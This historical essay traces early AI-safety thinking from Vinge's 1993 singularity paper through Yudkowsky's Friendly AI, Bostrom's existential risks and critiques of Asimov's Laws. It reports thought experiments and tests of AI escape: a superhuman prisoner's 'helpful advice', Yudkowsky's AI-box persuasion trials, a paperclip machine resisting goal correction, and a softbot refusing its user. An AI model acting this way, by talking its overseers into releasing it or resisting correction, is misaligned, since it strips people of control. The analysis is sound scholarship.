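In March 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He thought such intelligence could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain.

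Vinge said much more than Good had about why people could not prevent or control an intelligence explosion. He argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

Vinge doubted that physical confinement, which Eric Drexler had suggested, would hold superhuman machines. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time, and would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also opened the door. Vinge also distrusted built-in rules like Asimov's. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them.

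In the prison example, Vinge assumed without giving a reason that the machine would want to get out, as a human prisoner would. He was more careful about whether the singularity would happen, and said it might never come if single brain cells did far more computing than most researchers believed. If it did come, he thought people still had some freedom to set the "initial conditions".

Some of the people most interested in Vinge's idea were Extropians. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" who were active online in the 1990s. Members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In September 1998 they debated the singularity on their mailing list for two weeks, and Vinge joined in. A selection of 15 posts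 by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) begins with the question of whether people could understand posthumans at all. Anyone who hoped to design a safe superhuman mind would have to be able to understand it at least partly.

### An institute to build the machine

Yudkowsky was 20 and had no university degree when he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The previous September, in a message headed *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he had asked the Extropians how their own institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had found their first members and money, adding that they could surely guess why he wanted to know.

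On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity*. It proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005.

He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He believed a powerful enough superhuman AI could prevent that, so people had to build one first. Danger was therefore part of his thinking from the beginning, but he saw AI as the protection against it. The *Plan* treated government control of AI as an obstacle and said supporters should oppose or evade regulation and be prepared to move the work to Australia or China.

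Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. Until 2006, its tax returns gave its main purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A 2001 announcement, which appears on the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* page, gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The institute began developing its own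 programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and abandoned it in 2003.

These documents leave little doubt that the institute first meant to build advanced AI itself. From the start, it also intended the AI to be friendly, and it was already trying to interest other AI projects in that aim.

### Why a machine's goals need design

In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused work on his design for a seed AI to write what he called a small subpaper on the AI's goals. He announced the result in April 2001 under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* By then it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design. Version 1.0 followed in June.

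In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that an AI might quickly improve far beyond the human level. He argued that safety therefore could not depend on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it might outgrow both, and that it was unwise to assume people could restrain it by force. He proposed instead to give the AI goals that would lead it to act well when nobody could make it do so.

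Yudkowsky argued that human motives come from evolution, and that many people were wrong to assume an intelligent machine would share them. Animals that looked after themselves left more descendants, so selfishness became common. Retaliation also benefited animals that lived in groups. A person who gets punched in the nose feels an urge to hit back and needs self-control to resist it. An AI without this evolutionary history would have no such urge. It might still hit back, but only after working out that doing so served one of its goals.

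So the confined AI that Vinge imagined might not want to escape. Intelligence alone would not make an AI resent its makers, but by the same reasoning it would not make the AI kind either, because sympathy and fairness also evolved. Makers who want a machine to care about people have to design it to do so.

Yudkowsky thought a list of rules for every situation would not be enough. He imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both want fewer accidents but disagree violently about which side of the road to drive on. An AI with the rule "drive on the left" would be committed to one party's opinion, whereas an AI with the goal of reducing accidents could find out which side was safer. The example works because the parties share a goal and disagree only about facts. Yudkowsky admitted he could not think of an interesting real dispute so clear-cut.

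He also considered a machine that has to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into a computer to do it, killing everyone. He said this story frightens people because they can all see that the machine is behaving badly. If an AI could fully understand how people make that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise between safety and usefulness. But an AI could understand the judgement without caring about it, so its goals would still have to be set up correctly.

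In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the top goal, and every other goal, including the AI's own survival, is a means to it. The AI treats what its programmers say about Friendliness as evidence, not as a definition. Suppose the AI rates an action as equally likely to be Friendly or unfriendly, and programmers who are right nine times out of ten say it is unfriendly. The odds that the action is Friendly fall from 1:1 to 1:9, a 10% probability. A second, independent warning lowers them to 1:81, or about 1%.

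Such an AI would treat correction as useful evidence of what its goal really was. Good's machine, by contrast, chose operators who would never want to switch it off. But the calculation works only if the warnings are independent. If all the programmers share a mistaken belief, more warnings make the AI more confident in it, just as MedEthEx would have learned any error its ethicists shared. Nobody could test the design in 2001, because no program could represent a concept like Friendliness, let alone reason about it.

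### When the emphasis moved to danger

In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) find it unclear exactly when the institute turned from building advanced AI to studying its dangers. One reason is that Yudkowsky changed his mind years before the institute changed its stated purpose.

Timelines places the change in Yudkowsky's thinking between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He had believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so building one quickly seemed good for everyone, and work on Friendliness was a precaution. Once he gave up that belief, he saw an AI with the wrong goals as the disaster to avoid. He later described everything he had written up to 2002, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, as completely obsolete.

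In March 2002 Yudkowsky began testing Vinge's claim about confinement. He played an AI and tried, by typed messages alone, to persuade a volunteer to let him out. He succeeded in March and July 2002 and in August 2005, though he later wrote that he had lost two other attempts. The results are weak evidence about machines, since there were few trials and the participants kept the conversations secret. They do suggest that someone who has decided not to release an AI may still change their mind.

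By 2004 Yudkowsky was working on the question of whose values a powerful AI should follow. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he did not settle how much agreement the AI would need.

The institute's public statements changed more slowly, and its move from building AI to safety took most of the decade. In April 2004 a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied a passage from the institute's website that still called it "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In 2007 its tax return added the aim of encouraging research on safe and friendly AI, but developing a self-modifying AI still came first. In 2008 the institute helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source project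 to build general AI led by the institute's own director of research. In 2010 its stated purpose became to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and make humanity more likely to survive new technology.

The institute was small throughout. In 2004 it appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director and Michael Anissimov as advocacy director, and ran a campaign about the film *I, Robot*. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Besides Emerson and Anissimov, it had researchers including Yudkowsky and Michael Wilson that November. Between December 2005 and February 2006 the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations, so the appeal raised at least $200,000. In 2009 the institute reported that it had lost $118,803 to theft.

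### Bostrom's classification of disasters

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, approached the subject from the general study of catastrophes. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

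Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People have learned to deal with most dangers by trial and error, but he argued that this cannot work for existential risks because nobody could learn from the first error.

He divided existential disasters into these classes, with names that recall a line by T. S. Eliot:

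- A bang is a sudden disaster that causes extinction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into something beyond the human.
- In a shriek, a posthuman civilisation comes about, but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything that people value.

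Bostrom listed advanced AI under both bangs and shrieks. His example of a bang was a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar example the year before. A shriek could happen if a superintelligence served only a few people or had slightly wrong goals.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He presented this as his subjective opinion and did not derive it from separate estimates. His classification is useful even without the figure, because it separates cases that call for different precautions. But three of the four classes depend on whether humanity becomes posthuman, or on what a posthuman society is like. Someone who does not want humanity to become posthuman might not consider a crunch a disaster if people were living well.

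### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concerned superintelligence alone. Its best-known example is a machine that makes paperclips. The reasoning has these steps:

1. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.
2. Its designers choose its first goals, and a goal need not be sensible for a machine to pursue it intelligently.
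3. Suppose its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.
4. It then has a reason to turn first the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. It need not hate anyone, but people are in the way.
5. It also has a reason to resist any change to its goal, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.
6. It may be too powerful for anyone to stop, so its designers have to get the goal right before they switch it on.

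Wiener had already illustrated the third step with his bottle factory, and the danger of a process nobody can stop with his war machine. Bostrom added that the machine could itself have a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

Critics most need to deny the second step. Bostrom later defended it with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The thesis was his answer to the natural objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine that is intelligent in this sense could know that people find its goal pointless and still have no reason to give it up. The objection is stronger if intelligence includes wisdom, but then nobody can assume that a machine that is very good at planning would also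 be wise.

The fourth step assumes that the machine always tries to get as much as possible of one thing. Burden et al. note that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave this way, and that a superintelligence might not either. An obvious remedy is to ask for only a million paperclips, but Bostrom later replied that the machine could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. This reply assumes that the machine values every tiny gain in certainty. If its designers could make it accept a 99% chance of success, the argument would need another step.

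Bostrom also asked whether people should speed up or delay the arrival of superintelligence. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he was worried about nanotechnology. He reasoned that if superintelligence came first and went well, it could deal with nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both. He therefore favoured building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

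If n is the chance of disaster from nanotechnology and s is the chance of disaster from superintelligence, the total risk is s if superintelligence comes first and n + s − ns if nanotechnology does. With n = 20% and s = 30%, the totals are 30% and 44%, so Bostrom is right to want superintelligence first. But if the delay gave researchers time to reduce s to 10%, the second total would fall to 28%, and waiting would be slightly safer. His conclusion depends on how much extra time would help, which nobody knew in 2003.

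### A small part of a large gift

The money for Bostrom's institute came from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom had heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of the gift was enough to employ a few people for three years.

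Bostrom hired three researchers on temporary contracts with no teaching duties. One was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian, who started in January 2006. Bostrom wanted people who could work on subjects that had no established method yet.

The Future of Humanity Institute's remit was humanity's "big-picture questions", and in 2005 AI was only one of them. Ough reports that the early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement, including a European Union-funded project on improving mental abilities. The staff also studied how scientists might one day copy a human brain into a computer. The institute held a workshop on the gravest dangers to humanity, which Yudkowsky attended, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that covered asteroids and nuclear war as well as AI. The staff did not start spending much more of their time on AI until the 2010s.

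It was similar in size to the Singularity Institute at first, but a university employed its researchers and gave their work academic standing. The Singularity Institute had to persuade donors one at a time that it was worth supporting.

### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute held its first large public event, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, with money from Thiel. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed much of what the first four hoped for. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the event as a coming-out party for transhumanism.

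Later summits took place in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009. Their speakers included established researchers such as the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Cynthia Breazeal, and Peter Norvig of Google. Wendell Wallach, who worked on machine ethics, spoke in 2007. By 2011 the event was drawing about 1,000 people, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

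Attendance at the summits is a poor measure of support for work on Friendly AI, because many talks dealt with life extension, brain science or technological progress in general. When the institute sold the event in 2012, the commentator Joshua Fox welcomed the sale because he thought the summits had always been "off-topic" for the institute.

### Speculation and transhumanism

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation only about an even chance of surviving the century without a serious setback, but he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden et al., who are sympathetic to research on AI and extinction, think his scepticism was reasonable because the ideas then had no formal framework or observations to support them.

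Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, is much harsher in his conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He argues that speculation about advanced AI mixes science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. In his view, Bostrom assumed that superintelligence was possible without explaining how it would come about, and made the transhuman improvement of humanity a moral duty. He also sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

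Grba is right about the connections. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute sponsored the association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. Both institutes grew partly out of the Extropians' mailing list, and a novelist had popularised their central idea.

The usual reply is that an argument should be judged separately from its origins, so a critic has to find the false step in a transhumanist's argument. This is a good defence of the paperclip argument, which someone opposed to human enhancement could make equally well. In 1960, Wiener had reached a similar conclusion about badly chosen goals without any transhumanist hopes. Grba's objection about domination also doesn't apply to Bostrom's example, because the machine takes control only in order to make paperclips.

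People with the same background also disagreed. Late in 2008 Hanson, another Extropian, debated Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it became far more capable than everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that spread between competing groups, so that no single machine would get so far ahead. If Hanson was right, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes.

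The reply is weaker where the argument depends on its author's values. Grba says that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. The 2002 definition mentions neither, and Grba's description is closer to a version Bostrom published in 2013. But the 2002 classification does include, as an existential disaster, a future in which people go on living but humanity never becomes posthuman. A reader who rejects transhumanism has a good reason to reject that part and can still accept that extinction would be a disaster.

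Origins also matter when readers have to rely on an author's judgement. Vinge's dates and Bostrom's 25% did not come from data that others could check, so readers could reasonably ask whether hope or excitement had influenced them. Turing had defended conjecture in science as long as people made clear "which are proved facts and which are conjectures". Vinge and Bostrom mostly met this standard by presenting their numbers as personal estimates. *The Plan to Singularity* asked people to change the world on the basis of a forecast, and its author abandoned much of it within a year.

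The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 and now argues for an international halt to progress towards machines more intelligent than people. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty and a freeze on its hiring and fundraising.

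## What did the new researchers take from fiction, and what did they reject?

Grba's complaint that speculation about advanced AI draws on science fiction is partly documented, because several researchers named the stories they were using. They returned most often to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991) wrote that his readers kept asking about the Laws, believing that they guided AI research. He told these readers that the Laws did not.

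### The Laws as a specification

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993), an Australian specialist in information systems, read Asimov's stories as thought experiments. He examined the Laws as an engineer might examine a draft specification, asking whether such rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own. The article appeared in two parts in the IEEE magazine *Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994.

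Some of the trouble comes from words. In one story a robot is told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly", and because it is far stronger than a person, it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. "Human" is a more dangerous word, because the people who program a robot decide what it will recognise as human. If they define humans by skin colour or accent, the robot can kill everyone else without breaking a Law. Asimov imagined a robot that discriminates in this way in *Robots and Empire* (1985), though no such machine appears in Ascher's summaries of earlier stories.

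The First Law also gives no guidance about risk. Almost anything a robot does could hurt someone, and a robot that avoided all risk would be useless. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is plainly the right choice. It is harder to choose between a 50% chance of breaking someone's arm and a 1% chance of killing them, and the Law forbids both.

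A robot can also do harm without knowing it. One of Asimov's murderers has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it. Neither robot knows enough to see the danger. Clarke found a similar weakness in orders to wait. A burglar could disable an obedient robot guard by ordering it to do nothing until it hears its name.

Clarke also worried about how anyone would check that a robot still had the right Laws. In "Little Lost Robot", officials want robots to stop "rescuing" workers from short, harmless exposures to radiation, so they obtain some with no duty to prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

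Adding more laws did not help much. Asimov added a "Zeroth Law" in 1985, which put humanity above any individual. A robot then had to estimate harm to billions of people, which is much harder than estimating harm to one. Clarke worked out several more laws that the stories seemed to require, such as a ban on helping to build robots that are exempt from the Laws. The longer list was more complicated and still did not guarantee good behaviour. Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disproved the idea that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

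That conclusion is partly right. A coherent invented case can refute the claim that three particular rules always work, but it cannot show that every possible set of rules will fail. Many of the difficulties Clarke describes arise because the Laws use broad English words such as "harm". A rule that a lift must not move until its doors are closed avoids this problem, because a sensor can detect whether they are closed.

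Clarke's practical advice was mostly for people. He wanted professional bodies to revise their codes of ethics, designers to consider everyone a system affects, and lawmakers to settle in advance who pays when a robot hurts someone. Roboethicists took up similar questions ten years later.

### Teaching a program not to delete files

Daniel Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn part of the First Law into something a program could follow. They presented this work in a 1994 conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms". They said that Asimov had inspired them, and they thought that society would reject autonomous programs unless researchers could make them safe.

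Their main example is a "softbot", a software robot that carries out tasks on a computer. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it meets this request by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape.

The softbot uses a planner, a program that starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added constraints to this search. The stricter kind, "dont-disturb", names a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect documents, the condition for each file f is:

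C(f) = f is on tape, or f exists on the disk

A softbot's plan is safe if every file that is on disk or on tape at the start is still on at least one of them after every step. Deleting a file that is not on tape breaks this condition, so the plan fails. If the softbot copies the file to tape first, the condition still holds after the deletion. The softbot is responsible only for changes it makes itself, so it need not recover a file that someone lost last week.

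Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a threat, it has these options:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing and can go ahead.
- Confront: if the harm occurs only in certain circumstances, plan to prevent those circumstances.
- Evade: do something else that keeps the constraint true despite the effect.
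- Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting a file called paper.tex that is not on tape. It cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists. It cannot confront it, because the delete command always removes the file. So it must evade the problem by copying the file to tape first. If no safe plan exists, the softbot refuses to delete the file, disobeying its user as one of Asimov's robots would.

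The weaker kind of constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by compressing files again after searching them. Direct orders rank below safety but above tidiness, so the agent will leave a mess if it cannot do the job otherwise.

Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint, so three effects and two terms require about six comparisons. Weld and Etzioni chose this method over scoring every outcome because an agent looking for the highest score might have to examine every possible plan. Their constraints could still make the whole search longer, since a safe plan may be harder to find.

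Weld and Etzioni left out the second half of the First Law, the duty to prevent harm, and explained why it was difficult. An agent that tidied up after other people would not know what they were trying to do, and might put things away while they were still working. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for harm to prevent. Weld and Etzioni expected this duty to produce an annoying assistant, rather than the tyranny that Williamson's humanoids impose in "With Folded Hands".

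They also had no good way to limit waste. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but it might have to compare every recipe to find out how few it needs. They assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the world, that its actions had predictable effects, and that nobody else changed anything, which is false on an office network whenever a colleague saves a file.

Even in a perfectly predictable world, somebody has to write the constraints. The softbot could free space by deleting a program that the whole office was using, which would stop everyone's work but satisfy the constraint as long as there was a copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni had shown how a planner can respect a definition of harm, but they did not solve Wiener's problem of making sure the definition is right.

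### The objection on the robot's behalf

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, was more concerned with how the Laws would affect the robots. She wrote the paper for the 2005 machine ethics symposium and based it on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Its hero, Andrew, is a robot servant who becomes an artist, wins his freedom in court and wants people to accept him as human. When he is on his way to a library, bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and the First Law stops him from fighting back.

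Anderson concluded that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not robots have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. If a robot has moral standing, she argued, the Laws wrongly make it a slave. If it has none, she still thought the Laws were a mistake, drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that animals have no moral standing but that people who are cruel to them become hard towards other people. She applied the same reasoning to robots that look or behave like humans.

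Anderson did not claim that it was easy to tell which possibility was true. Philosophers have proposed several tests for moral standing, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness and the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. Andrew seems to pass them all, but a sceptic could say of a real robot that someone had programmed it to talk that way. This was one of her reasons for starting with advisers such as MedEthEx. A program's advice about patients does not depend on whether the program itself has moral standing, whereas the moral choices a machine makes for itself do. Starting with advisers therefore let her work around the question of robot rights, which EURON's contributors had postponed as premature.

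The argument about slavery is persuasive if a robot is like Andrew. The Kantian argument depends on a factual claim, that abusing humanlike machines makes people treat one another worse. Anderson illustrates this with the bullies, who go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew, but Asimov invented that scene, so it is not evidence for the claim. Anderson objects to what the Laws permit, and a legal ban on damaging robots might protect them without any change to their programs. As she recognised, the Kantian argument gets stronger the more a machine resembles a person, so it hardly applies to disk-cleanup software.

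Anderson interpreted this story as Asimov's rejection of his own Laws. Her interpretation is reasonable, but she doesn't report him giving an opinion of the Laws. The conversation she reports, about how he came to write the story, concerned a commission for the American bicentennial.

### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The Singularity Institute took its objections to the Laws to a wider audience when 20th Century Fox released the film *I, Robot* on 16 July 2004. It had announced plans for a website campaign in May, in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). The institute's plan, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), presented the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's own work, since he had often written about how the Laws fail. *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) told the Extropians' mailing list about the finished site the day before the film opened.

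In its press release, the Singularity Institute said the site would have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list on subjects such as cognitive science and nanotechnology. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" in discussion of AI's promise and dangers. He thought the Laws looked extremely dangerous as an approach to moral AI, and contrasted them with the institute's own research on a mind that would be "humane in nature". He was comparing rules that had failed in stories with a design that nobody had built.

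The film supported part of the institute's case, because its central computer decides that the Laws oblige it to protect humanity from itself and tries to take over. But the institute had reached its view without the film. In November 1999 a member of the Extropians' list said that arguments on Yudkowsky's website had turned him against the Laws. Finlayson (1999), in *Re: Asimov Laws*, replied that he still thought the Laws were well founded and that Asimov was one of his heroes.

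### Are stories evidence?

Yudkowsky also objected to how people used fiction in arguments. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay published on 16 October 2007, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented and selected for a story. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

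Something is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Studios would make films about machine revolts whether or not a revolt was likely, because revolts sell tickets. Someone who puts the odds of a revolt at 1 to 9 therefore has no reason to change them, however many such films exist.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a story cannot express uncertainty, because its author must choose one course of events. Each added detail makes a plot more vivid but less probable. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%.

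Yudkowsky's view annoyed some readers. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, quotes Jim Fehlinger's complaint that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The post names Yudkowsky and Michael Anissimov as the people Fehlinger meant, and describes the trend as spreading to bioethics. But Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than the one Fehlinger attacked. It rules out using a story to show that something is likely, but still allows people to get ideas from fiction.

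Clarke's article is a good example of the second use. He used the stories to find weaknesses in a design, not to estimate how often robots would get stuck or misunderstand a word, and readers can check each weakness by thinking about the design. Weld and Etzioni went further, because anyone with a computer could see whether a planner would delete the wrong files. An expert's story may also contain a sound forecast, but the evidence for it is the expert's reasons, which an essay can give more clearly.

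Fiction is limited even as a source of ideas, because writers prefer dangers that make good plots. A researcher who relied on it could easily miss duller dangers, such as biased lending decisions. Yudkowsky's examples, such as the machine that turns the solar system into a computer, are also invented, but they are easier to assess than a film because he stated the goal and the assumptions and asked readers to examine the steps between them.

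### People who did both

Vinge's idea of the singularity came partly from a difficulty in writing fiction. He had been publishing science fiction since the 1960s when he presented his paper on the singularity in 1993. In it he suggested that science fiction writers may have felt the problem first. When they tried to write specific stories about future technology, they increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not portray minds greater than their own.

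It reached at least one important reader, Yudkowsky, through a book of stories, Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. He read the book at 16 and has said that a passage in Vinge's commentary on one of the stories decided what he would do with his life.

Marvin Minsky recalled that after he read "Runaround" in 1942, when he was 14, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. He later wrote an afterword for Vinge's *True Names* and co-wrote a novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison. Clarke cites a similar claim that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, became interested in robots by reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. But the book came out in 1950, when Engelberger was 25, so if he was a teenager he must have read the stories in magazines.

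Researchers also influenced fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted Minsky and Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel credits them with a future breakthrough in growing artificial brains. Good had already published his argument about the ultraintelligent machine, so HAL cannot have been its source.

These statements show that fiction drew some people to the subject, but not that it gave them their conclusions. Minsky remembered a question about how minds work rather than a fear of robots, and Yudkowsky came to reject the Laws that Finlayson admired.

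### What lasted

Researchers kept some of fiction's vocabulary. "Robot" came from Čapek's play, and Asimov claimed to have coined "robotics" in 1942, so "roboethics" comes partly from fiction. Researchers also kept the conflict between obeying people and protecting them, which Weld and Etzioni took directly from Asimov.

The new researchers took much less from stories of robot revolt. The machines that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared have no human motives such as resentment, so they are closer to Williamson's humanoids than to Čapek's robots. Neither man seems to have credited Williamson with the idea.

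Few of these researchers still hoped that a short list of rules would make a powerful machine safe. *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, a slide on AI researcher Bill Hibbard's website, gives the reason: laws are ambiguous and need judges, and nobody wants "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". For narrower jobs, where designers could define the terms exactly, researchers still used rules, such as Weld and Etzioni's constraint on deleting files. Arkin hoped to do something similar with the laws of war.

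Others kept Asimov's format but changed who had to obey the laws. Robin Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed three laws of "responsible robotics" in *Beyond Asimov*. The first forbids people to put a robot to work unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

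## Was it a movement by the end of the 2000s?

By 2009 roboethics, machine ethics and the institutes for advanced AI each met some of the five tests, but not the same ones.

| Test | Roboethics | Machine ethics | Advanced-AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Yes: good conduct by people who design, make and use robots | Yes: machines that follow moral principles | Partly: safe advanced AI was one institute's purpose, but only one of the other's subjects |
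| Organisation | Yes, but small: an IEEE committee and the Scuola di Robotica | No | Yes: two institutes with paid staff |
| Recurring meetings | Yes: five between 2004 and 2009 | Partly: two AAAI meetings, then sessions at other conferences | Yes: a Singularity Summit almost every year from 2006 |
| Dedicated money | Partly: European grants for fixed periods | Partly: an American research grant | Yes: part of a large gift to Oxford, and private donors |
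| Recognition from outsiders | Partly: an engineers' institute and some public bodies | Partly: AI researchers' meetings and a journal issue | Partly: Oxford, donors and the press, but few AI researchers |

Roboethics was a small movement among engineers. People came back to its meetings, more than 50 of them contributed to the Roadmap, and the IEEE committee did not depend on Veruggio, since its members were Dario, Arkin and Tanie. Its weakness was funding, because the European Union's Ethicbots project ended in April 2008 and the committee had no budget to keep the work going.

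Machine ethics was a research field but not yet a movement. Its researchers shared an aim and argued usefully about methods, but they had no society or institute, and the Andersons did much of the organising. It is unclear who would have called the next meeting if the Andersons had lost interest in 2007. Still, a few good programs would have helped the research more than additional members.

Unlike the other two groups, the institutes had paid staff and donors. They also count as a small movement, though its cause was wider than AI, since the Singularity Summits and the Future of Humanity Institute both covered many other subjects.

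### Acquaintances more than colleagues

A single movement would also need an aim that all three groups shared. They did have some contact. Harris traces one line of influence from J. Storrs Hall's essay "Ethics for Machines" (2000), which cited Kurzweil and Moravec. Michael Anderson reportedly credited Hall with the term "machine ethics", and Veruggio cited Hall in 2006. An essay that drew on transhumanist writers therefore reached both academic fields.

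Some people also moved between the groups. Arkin worked in both roboethics and machine ethics, and Wallach, who wrote on machine ethics, spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit. In 2006 the philosopher Peter Asaro proposed that robot ethics should cover the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and how people treat robots. His proposal would have joined roboethics to machine ethics and added robot rights.

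But few people worked toward a common aim. EURON's contributors had put off machine ethics, and their ten-year limit excluded most of what interested the Singularity Institute. A roboticist could support everything in the Roadmap and still think Friendly AI was a waste of time.

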